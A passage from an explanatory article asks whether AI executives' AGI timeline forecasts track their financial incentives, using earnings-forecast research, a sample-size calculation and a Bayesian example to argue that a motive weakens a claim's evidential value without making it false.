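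### Has anyone measured the effect?

No published study seems to have compared AI executives' AGI dates with their incentives. Tangermann quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who called AGI "a sci-fi marketing ploy", and Marcus says Musk's predictions help his companies' share prices. Giansiracusa and Marcus may both be right, but neither measured whether firms announce earlier dates when they need money.

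The closest research is about company earnings forecasts. Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken, two accounting researchers, found in 2005 that managers were more willing to bias these forecasts to suit their incentives when investors would find the bias harder to detect. AGI forecasts are among the hardest to check, so there should be plenty of room for bias. But companies report their profits within months, so researchers can take thousands of earnings forecasts, calculate how wrong a typical one is and look for a pattern in the errors, which nobody can yet do for AGI forecasts.

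Ten firms are far too few for such a study. Suppose 60 percent of challengers and 20 percent of hyperscalers really do give short dates, which would be a large difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent level of significance, a researcher would need about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.8)}{(0.6 - 0.2)^2} \approx 20$$

firms of each kind. There probably aren't 20 hyperscalers in the world. The firms also aren't independent, since their leaders read each other's essays and hire each other's staff. When Zuckerberg, Suleyman and Wu all started talking about superintelligence within six months of one another in 2025, that was probably closer to one event than to three. So the ten firms can't show that market position has no effect on timelines. They do show that it isn't a reliable guide to any particular leader, because four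 of the five clear challengers do the opposite of what it predicts.

A better study would compare many statements by the same people. Researchers could collect every dated claim an executive made, sort them by the milestone they predict, and check whether the predicted wait gets shorter in the months before a share sale and longer afterwards. They would also have to record interviews in which an executive didn't give a date when asked. Otherwise the data would leave out Liang's silence, which is some of the best evidence on this question.

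### A motive doesn't make a claim false

Even proof that Musk gives short dates to raise money wouldn't show that AGI is far away, because its arrival depends on what researchers can build. Zuckerberg had a large spending plan to defend when he predicted in January 2025 that AI would soon work as a mid-level engineer, but his prediction was roughly right for his rivals' coding agents.

A motive does reduce how much anyone can learn from the claim. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance of AGI within two years, and then an executive says it will arrive by then. If the executive would say so 90 percent of the time when it was true and 60 percent of the time when it wasn't, your estimate should rise to

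$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 39\ \text{percent}.$$

If an executive would make the same forecast 90 percent of the time whether or not it was true, hearing it should leave your estimate at 30 percent. People who dismiss a forecast as hype often make the mistake of lowering their estimate, say to 10 percent, because the executive has shares to sell. They are still letting the executive's incentives change their estimate, but downward.

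By the same reasoning, a claim that hurts the speaker deserves more attention than another promise of AGI next year. Liang told people who were about to invest in DeepSeek that nobody knew how to solve continual learning, and Musk admitted that his next model was worse than a competitor's. Neither had an obvious reason to make this up, but either could be mistaken, and Liang could also be wrong about how long continual learning will take to solve.
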